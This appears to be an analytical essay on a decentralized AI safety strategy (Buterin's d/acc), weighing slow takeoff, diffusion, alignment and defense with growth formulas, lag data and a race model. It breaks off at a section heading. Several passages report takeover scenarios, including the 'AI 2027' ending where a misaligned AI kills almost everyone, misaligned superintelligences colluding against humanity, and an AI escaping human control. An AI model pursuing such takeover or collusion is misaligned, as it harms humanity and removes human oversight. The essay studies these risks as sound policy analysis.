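# Tensions among the preconditions for a decentralized AI strategy

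## What is a decentralized AI strategy, and what must be true for it to work?

A decentralized AI strategy is a plan for surviving very capable AI by having many actors check one another and defend themselves, rather than relying on a single company, government or AI system as guardian. Firms, states, hospitals and private citizens would all have their own strong AI, and would be protected well enough that nobody, human or machine, could use AI to overpower the rest.

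Two dangers motivate plans of this kind. The first is that AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work may pursue goals their makers never intended, and people may permanently lose control of them. The second is that someone may use fully obedient systems to start a pandemic or take over a country.

Convergence Analysis, a research organization that works on AI governance, uses the military term *theory of victory* for a complete answer to such dangers. A theory of victory pairs an endgame with a strategy. The endgame is a state of the world in which the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction, or something as permanent) stays negligible, and the strategy is a believable path to it. The group says the endgame's expected time to failure should be several hundred or several thousand years, because even a 1% annual risk leaves only a 37% chance of getting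 through a century. The endgame should also leave humanity free to change its mind later. The strategy has to consist of actions somebody can take, rather than rely on luck, and it should work whether AI arrives early or late, improves quickly or slowly, and proves easy or hard to make safe.

The group compares three candidates. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development past some threshold. Under an "AI Leviathan", one well-controlled AI system, or one agency equipped with it, enforces safety on everybody else. The third is defensive acceleration, in which the protective uses of AI outpace the harmful ones and keep outpacing them. A decentralized strategy builds on this third candidate, which needs no central guardian.

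Defensive acceleration is attractive because AI can protect directly, for instance by finding a flaw in a program before an attacker does. A nuclear bomb cannot stop an incoming bomb; it can only threaten retaliation. But developers and thieves can copy a trained AI model, which they cannot do with a bomb, so AI may spread far faster than nuclear weapons did. Convergence Analysis thinks the end state of defensive acceleration would be secure if the world reached it, but has more doubts about the path there. Companies seeking profit have no special reason to build protective technology first, and it can be hard to tell beforehand whether an invention will mostly help attackers or defenders. The group suggests that defensive acceleration might work better alongside something like a moratorium than alone.

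### Buterin's version

The best-known plan of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technical progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead to the right direction. He called his program d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others. The program favors technologies that make it easier to protect than to harm and that do not give more power to a central authority.

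Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that the program needs defense, decentralization and acceleration together. Without defense, spreading powerful technology regardless of whether it favors attackers leaves the world at constant risk of catastrophe or leads someone to take over as a permanent protector. Without decentralization, everyone depends on a center that may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He wants safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". As an example, he imagines a city in 2042 facing a new virus. Pocket air testers get a software update that detects it, filtered air slows its spread, any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open instructions, and the outbreak dies out without anyone taking command.

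Half a year later he applied the idea to "AI 2027", the most widely discussed story of AI doom, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published in April 2025. The scenario describes how superhuman AI might arrive. In the darker of its two endings, the leading American company races a Chinese rival, wrongly believes it has made its AI safe, and trusts it with more and more responsibility. By mid-2030 one AI, Consensus-1, controls the world and kills almost everyone.

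In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) mostly did not dispute the scenario's forecast of rapid progress, but he did dispute its ending. The scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves, even though it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He used rough figures on how far such measures could cut the spread of disease to argue that wiping out humanity cleanly would be much harder than the scenario suggests.

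Buterin's defenses have three preconditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. All three fail if one AI is vastly better than any other. The central claim of the piece is therefore that defense is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". On Buterin's account, concentrating AI in few hands is a large part of what makes defense hopeless, so capability has to spread. Many people who favor concentration start from the premise that defense is hopeless.

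Buterin still thinks it is good to slow down superintelligent AI. He doesn't think openness makes it good to speed up the most capable models, and he has sketched a way to pause most of the world's AI computing in an emergency. But he rejects relying on a single guardian, even a well-meaning one. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) attacks "Plan C", which Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Under this plan, safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves at the dangerous point, work on making their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that everybody in such a race believes they are the good guys. But Alexander's first choice, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

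### What would break the strategy

For a decentralized AI strategy to work, at least four things must be true. Takeoff must be slow, or one developer's AI could leap so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Capability must spread fast, or everyone outside a few laboratories could be left without the means to defend themselves. Alignment must be easy, or many actors could end up with systems they cannot trust. Finally, defense must keep pace with attack, or any one of thousands of capable actors could do catastrophic harm.

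**Slow takeoff** means that AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it over years. A sudden jump could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all the others. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Buterin distinguished three shapes of growth. If every AI grows exponentially, existing ratios of power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a step, where whoever first makes some breakthrough uses it to find the next ones before anyone else can.

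As a toy example, suppose two developers differ only in their starting capabilities, which are 1.1 and 1. If each grows in proportion to its current level (dx/dt = x), the leader stays 10% ahead forever. If each grows in proportion to the square of its level (dx/dt = x²), then capability at time t is x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. The leader is then 1.8 times as capable as the follower at t = 0.8, and 11 times as capable at t = 0.9.

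The speed of AI progress also determines how large a capability gap a given delay creates. If capability doubles every d months, a follower who is L months behind faces a leader 2^(L/d) times as capable. Buterin's reply cites a doubling time of about seven months, as of mid-2025, for the length of task that AI could finish alone. At that pace, a leader six months ahead would be 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable. Task length is a crude stand-in for power, but the formula helps observers judge whether takeoff is slow. Takeoff is slow as long as doubling times stay long compared with the delays between developers, and no single new system covers most of the distance from human level to far beyond it.

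The date at which AI reaches human level is a separate question from how quickly it improves afterward. AI could reach that level in 2027 and then improve gradually for ten years, or reach it in 2045 and make the same gains within a month. An early date does hurt the strategy, because it leaves less time to prepare, and Buterin concedes that his arguments are stronger the later AI arrives. But the rapid progress of recent years (his latest essay contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026) is more direct evidence about the date than about the pace afterward.

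**Fast diffusion** means that AI capability spreads quickly from the leading developers to others. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, with those of closed models. Two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models (the most capable at the time) released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The result is based largely on 70 tests of narrow skills, and the lag was somewhat longer on extended exercises that resemble a real intrusion. The lag is also measured from public release, so it excludes any months during which a company kept a model to itself.

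Replying to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) thinks a six-month lead is probably too big during an explosion of AI progress, because defenders that far behind would lose to strategies they had not thought of. He would feel better with several companies within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson, commenting on the post, thought six months would be fine because an AI takeover and the physical defenses against it would both take years to build, which makes a half-year handicap small. They disagree more about how fast factories and hardware can follow software, which neither can observe yet, than about diffusion. A checkable definition of fast diffusion should therefore require that defenders get a capability before its owner, or someone who steals it, can turn it into an overwhelming advantage, without specifying a number of months.

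To "get" a capability can mean gaining access to it, which is being able to use it, or adopting it, which is actually using it. A water utility has access to an open-weight model the day it appears online, but may keep running its pumps on unpatched software for ten years. The lag measures only access. Measuring adoption would require counting, for example, the share of hospitals, utilities and software maintainers that use current AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Sometimes access and adoption coincide. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened. But a technology company under attack is an unusually willing adopter.

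**Easy alignment** means that most developers have the resources to make AI systems reliably do what they are meant to do. d/acc promises safety without good AIs in charge, but it still needs easy alignment because the defenders' tools are AIs too. Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is "explicitly loyal to them", to help them see through manipulation by a stronger system. Kokotajlo replies that in the dark ending of "AI 2027" nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there are no such AIs to give people.

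Having many AI companies offers only limited protection. Abram Demski, another commenter there, pointed out that hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might all go wrong in the same way. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences could cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson doubted that they would deal only with each other, since a single defector could expose the rest to humans and bargain for a reward. If he is right, a few trustworthy systems near the frontier might be enough, in which case the "most developers" condition is stricter than necessary.

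The usual measure of how easy alignment is would be the alignment tax, the extra time or money needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one of equal ability. Kokotajlo expects the tax to set a company back by more than three months, which is longer than the gap he wants between competitors. By this measure, alignment is easy if a developer can spend the extra time or money without falling too far behind to matter, and if developers outside the richest few can do the same.

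The condition covers alignment with what the developer or user wants, not with everyone's interests. An AI that faithfully serves a user who is planning a massacre is still aligned in this narrower sense. A decentralized strategy relies on the narrower sense because it gives many people AI that works for them, so it needs another way to deal with malicious users.

**Defense keeping pace** is supposed to be that other way. It means that protective measures are in place before new means of attack can cause catastrophic harm. This differs from the related idea of a favorable offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to cause harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. A software patch may be far cheaper than the attack it blocks and still arrive a week too late. The test, applied separately to each kind of attack, is whether the people at risk have installed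 something that stops it before a capable and hostile group could first carry it out on a catastrophic scale.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, questioned this condition in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. Some heavy users of chatbots had developed delusions, and he asked where the AI for talking people out of them was and why nobody had built it beforehand. This is only one case, but it is a fair example of a defense that was technically within reach and still came late.

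### How firm the list is

No single author lists these four conditions together, so the list is a reconstruction. Diffusion and defense come from Buterin, and the slow takeoff comes from his remarks on growth. Convergence Analysis names takeoff speed and the difficulty of technical safety among the unknowns that a theory of victory has to withstand. The insistence on alignment comes mainly from critics. Someone else might group the conditions differently, for example by treating diffusion as part of defense, since defenders can do little without AI.

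The conditions also come in degrees. A takeoff may last two years or fifteen, and defense may hold against hackers but fail against other threats. A shortfall in one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, a faster takeoff shortens the lag that defenders can tolerate. So "all four hold" means that the conditions are met in a combination good enough to prevent catastrophe.

### The case that such a world cannot be defended

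The most thorough rejection of the idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four futures. One of them, "Light-Touch", is a world much like the present, in which private companies develop AI without heavy intervention from the US government. Barnett and Scher rate its risks of misuse and loss of control as high, and write that they know of no satisfactory explanation of how the current trajectory could continue without a major risk of extinction.

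They consider three ways it could end well. One actor might gain a decisive strategic advantage and impose control. Countries might reach an agreement that lets each monitor the others' AI projects. Or democratic countries might develop defensive technology so good that other people's AI is no longer a threat, a possibility for which they cite Buterin. They argue that all three require alignment to be relatively easy and defenses to secure the world against rogue actors. They think alignment may be very hard, and they do not believe defense can stay ahead of offense in every domain that matters.

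The argument depends on the word "every." Once advanced AI has spread to many actors, terrorists will be among them, and threats of retaliation can't deter a suicide attacker. Defenders would therefore have to block each catastrophic weapon outright, and Barnett and Scher think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to build than to stop. Buterin sets a lower bar for defense. He argues that if an attack would probably fail in part, that is enough to discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position and has something to lose. That seems reasonable for such an AI, but it doesn't address terrorists, and a strategy that spreads capability has to deal with both.

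Kokotajlo also worries about the limits of passive defense. Buterin prefers defenses that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") to ones that hunt down attackers, and Kokotajlo agrees that such protection is better where it is available. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is not feasible. Even if France secured its power grid against hacking by a superintelligence, it could still lose to that superintelligence's army of robots.

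The MIRI argument applies only partly to the decentralized strategy. Light-Touch describes how a government behaves, whereas a decentralized strategy concerns where safety comes from, and one is possible without the other. Buterin, for example, supports legal liability for the harm that AI does and a treaty on the most advanced hardware, neither of which is especially light. In the defensive ending that Barnett and Scher describe, US actors build the protective technology and use it to hold off adversaries, which is much less decentralized than what Buterin has in mind. They also acknowledge that accelerating defense may avert some risks in practice, and that their preferred halt is difficult to implement and not a complete strategy.

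Relying on a single guardian also has demanding preconditions. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin objects to Plan C partly because it assumes that a powerful system can be aligned at all and that the front-runner can stay in control during a high-pressure race. But a guardian needs alignment to succeed only once, where it matters most, while the decentralized strategy needs it to succeed widely and has three other preconditions that must hold at the same time.

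The probability that all four conditions hold can't be found by estimating each one separately and multiplying, because the conditions affect one another and some of the same facts bear on several of them. Open-weight models, for instance, are outside central control by design, which is why they are useful to defenders who do not trust the center. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the AI industry also expects such models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The faster they spread, the more likely the diffusion condition is to be met, but the less time defenders have before attackers hold the same tools. Judging whether the strategy can work therefore also requires asking whether the reasons for expecting one condition to hold count for or against the others.

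## Does a slow takeoff spread AI capability or entrench the leaders?

A slow takeoff gives the rest of the world more time to catch up with the leading AI developers, but it also gives the leaders more time to extend their lead by ordinary commercial means. Which effect is stronger depends largely on why the takeoff is slow, and some of the most likely causes would also slow the spread of AI.

### What a four-month lag is worth

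A fixed lag illustrates Buterin's growth argument from the 80,000 Hours interview. If capability grows exponentially and a follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, the leader always has 1.26 times the follower's capability when capability doubles every 12 months, and 2.52 times when it doubles every 3 months.

Under faster-than-exponential growth, a leader's relative advantage grows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind, so tracking only the lag in months would miss the change. In the model dx/dt = x², capability x is 1/(T − t), where t is the present and T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. Real growth would have to depart from the formula before then, but the formula may still describe the approach. A follower L months behind has capability 1/(T − t + L), so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + L/(T −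 t). With a constant four-month lag, the leader is 1.17 times as capable as the follower when 24 months remain, twice as capable when 4 months remain, and five times as capable when 1 month remains. To hold the ratio at 2, the follower would have to cut its lag to one month by the time one month remained.

If capability grows exponentially, a 16-month lag with a 12-month doubling time leaves the leader 2.52 times as capable as the follower, the same ratio as a 4-month lag with a 3-month doubling time. A slow takeoff therefore narrows the gap only if it slows the leaders more than it slows those catching up. If it slows both equally, defenders gain time to install protections, but they face a leader just as far ahead in capability.

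### How leaders could use the time

The leaders' most obvious advantage is money. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the developer with the most customers can afford the largest training run. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Part of that money buys more computing power, which helps produce better models, which bring in more revenue. This loop could repeat many times in a takeoff lasting ten years, but would barely get started in one lasting a few weeks.

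But the same figures show a leader losing ground. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, from a smaller base. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra reached a similarly mixed view in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), finding that the leading developers were competing fiercely but that economies of scale and scope might concentrate the market later. Anthropic was already an incumbent, so its rise is weak evidence that a newcomer could do the same. Money may be entrenching a small group of companies without settling which of them is ahead. That is better than a single winner, but still far from a world in which hospitals and private citizens can hold their own.

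User data may turn out to matter as much as money. Developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight AI, argues that this makes contact with real users more valuable. If engineers use a company's coding assistant all day, the company can see where it fails and might train on their feedback directly. The maker of an open-weight model gets nothing back when someone runs it on a private server. The article identifies this as the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate.

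The newsletter also regards the race between open and closed models as largely a question of who can afford to keep going. No one has settled which business strategies can support giving models away. The newsletter expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps by late 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. If that is right, a slow takeoff is worse for these developers than a quick one, because they would have to fund their work for longer.

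Yet the newsletter also calls it surprising that closed developers hadn't already pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power they had. It notes that training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving one to many customers. As AI becomes more powerful, governments and companies have more reason to pay for models that no single supplier can take away from them. A slow takeoff would also give that demand more time to grow.

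Leaders could also benefit from regulation. They can use years of high revenue to pay lobbyists, and a rule that costs every developer the same amount hurts small ones most. Sincere safety concerns can also lead to rules that favor the leaders. Interconnects predicts that each alarming new closed model will prompt demands that nobody ever release an open-weight equivalent, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos did. It predicts burdensome rules but argues that an outright ban would be impossible to implement, because some other country would train and release such models.

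Finally, a slow takeoff gives leaders time to buy their rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, and licensed its models. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. Any one such deal may be harmless, but leaders could make many of them during a takeoff that lasts several years.

### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

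In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff (he called it "soft") could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He drew an analogy with the industrial era, when, in his view, a country 30 years ahead of its neighbors could have conquered them, as the Germany of 1939 could have if transported back to 1910. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between just under four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology and can arise without any sudden step.

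One critic replied that the transported Germany would collapse because it depended on trade and supply networks that didn't exist in 1910. Tsarist Russia, for example, couldn't have sold it what the Soviet Union sold it until 1941. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could take western Europe before its economy failed, then use the industry there. The critic doubted this, arguing that Germany had too little fuel and ammunition in reserve and that the industry of 1910 couldn't have made up the shortfall, so the tanks would have run out of gas. Kokotajlo conceded that the critic might be right.

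The critic also cited Afghanistan, where the United States invaded with an overwhelming technological advantage and still lost politically. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. I think the argument about fuel applies better to AI. A developer with a lead in AI software still needs factories, power plants and raw materials to exploit it, and if getting them takes two years, its rivals have that long to respond.

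Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that a slow takeoff would spread capability, because several projects would improve at once and none would get a massive lead. In a fast takeoff, the first project could reach technologies that would otherwise be decades or centuries off. Pimpale thinks current methods point to a takeoff of months to years at the quickest, and lists further obstacles to a decisive advantage: a new weapon needs physical experiments, armed forces have to learn to use it, the victim may still be able to retaliate, and secrets leak.

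Pimpale also counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. For several years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower balked at the likely number of deaths. That restraint is encouraging if the leader is a democratic government, but much less so if it is an AI system that has escaped human control. A leader willing to use its advantage also has a reason to hurry, because in a slow takeoff the advantage may not last.

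### When one cause slows both

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting gradual change. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around them. Adoption is even slower in dangerous or heavily regulated work, often for good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

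This argument is mainly about AI's effects, whereas takeoff, as used here, concerns its capabilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think the outside world limits how fast capabilities can improve. Self-driving cars, for example, have to learn from real roads, and developers can only put them on more roads as they prove safe. Where AI needs that kind of experience, slow adoption also slows the improvement of its capabilities.

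If bottlenecks in adoption are significant, takeoff is more likely to be slow, but so is diffusion. A hospital that takes ten years to trust a diagnostic tool will probably also take a long time to trust an AI that defends its network. Anyone who expects a slow takeoff because of these bottlenecks should therefore expect defenders to adopt AI more slowly too, although the bottlenecks have less effect on access to AI.

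The bottlenecks also don't affect everyone equally. An AI company that uses its own models to write code and run experiments doesn't need a regulator's approval or have to rebuild an old factory. A few companies could therefore progress quickly while adoption stays slow everywhere else, which would be worse for a decentralized strategy than if everyone moved slowly.

### How far behind open-weight models are

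Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it measured how long it had been since the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

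That change is too small to show much entrenchment, and the method favors open models. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months in hacking ability. It also includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, which is closer to what a private citizen would experience.

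The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. In the same comparison, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Some of the difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that don't always set them up well. Private tests are probably still the better guide to what a defender gets. With capability doubling every seven months, a four-month lag makes the leader 1.5 times as capable, and a ten-month lag makes it 2.7 times as capable.

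All these figures also leave out the months before a closed model's release. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the public lag is four months but the actual lag is seven. At a three-month doubling time, this correction raises the leader's advantage from 2.5 to 5 times. Epoch acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data include an internal model a step beyond GPT-6.2, its strongest public model.

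The months before a model's release matter most if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer can use an unreleased model for research as soon as it works. The lag between released models is therefore a reasonable measure of what customers are missing, but it may badly understate the lead that could become decisive.

### The gap in computing power

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so those companies' chip supply affects how fast capability spreads. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye used satellite images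 of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the data center probably held.

This comparison covers only two sites, but the national picture looks no better for China. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, accounting for both the number of chips and the performance of each.

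Despite a disadvantage that large in computing power, Chinese developers have so far lagged by months, so computing power clearly doesn't translate directly into time. This is partly because they have had American help. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, lists three sources: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own (called distillation). In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three. Parekh, a technology commentator, shows the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Interconnects had predicted that restrictions on distillation would not decide the balance. The lag over the next year should give some indication of who is right, and of how much the earlier spread of AI capability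 depended on the leaders tolerating it.

### Is progress speeding up?

In his 2024 interview, Buterin said AI progress over the previous year had been slower than many people expected. He said one possible reason was that developers had jumped from tiny training budgets to enormous ones, which they could do only once. Evidence from late 2026 suggests otherwise.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending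 on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the leader's advantage for a given lag. A four-month lag that used to make the leader 1.5 times as capable would now make it 2.2 times as capable. Readers can't check most of the evidence behind the acceleration estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. The redactions may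 well be prudent, but they also show a leader deliberately slowing the spread of know-how.

AI progress can speed up and still be a slow takeoff if it settles at the new pace. The danger is that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist doubts that it is compounding. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later. If so, this was partly diffusion, though between two of the world's richest developers.

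Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this reading some support. Epoch fitted several growth curves, including a hyperbola like the 1/(T − t) formula, to four measures of progress. Three of the measures showed acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest, fitted those three best. The data can't rule out a hyperbola, however, because the early part of a hyperbola looks much like a straight line.

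OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a sharper change. Loss measures the model's prediction error. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

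This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which supplied much of the progress in the years when the loss curve was nearly flat. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and applied its accumulated research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. The catch-up explanation seems plausible, and if it is right, the drop should level off. But even a one-time jump can widen a lead if followers can't afford to copy it.

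Whether the acceleration continues may depend on chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labor, since Anthropic has already roughly doubled its speed. He still finds it plausible that the shortage will limit progress later, and considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

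If computing power becomes the limit, takeoff will be slower, which a decentralized strategy requires. But whoever has the most chips will then make most of the further progress, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

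## Does fast diffusion make developers race and cut safety?

When capability spreads quickly, developers have rivals close behind them, and a company that delays a release for safety work can lose its lead. In the standard model of this problem, adding teams and narrowing the gaps between them usually makes disaster more likely. Diffusion can offset this effect by making it less harmful to lose the race, but the reduction in harm has to be large.

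### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect, because only the first AI counts.

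A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so it doesn't care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, the gaps between teams are usually too large for that to change who wins. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can beat a careful rival by dropping its precautions.

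Armstrong and his coauthors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing on its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses safety level s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects cancel when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en.

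With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5 and the chance rises to 80%. In the two-team case, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5. They can't reach that outcome without coordinating, because if both were fully careful, either would gain by being slightly less careful.

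The safety level a team chooses also depends on what it knows. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The second team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to Δ/e to prevent this. If the top two capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

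With µ = 1, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters (µ). In all three cases, risk falls as skill matters more or enmity declines.

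Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and when they know every team's capability. It lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

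Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and encouraging groups to merge. A decentralized strategy can use the first two, but mergers work directly against it.

### How diffusion changes the race

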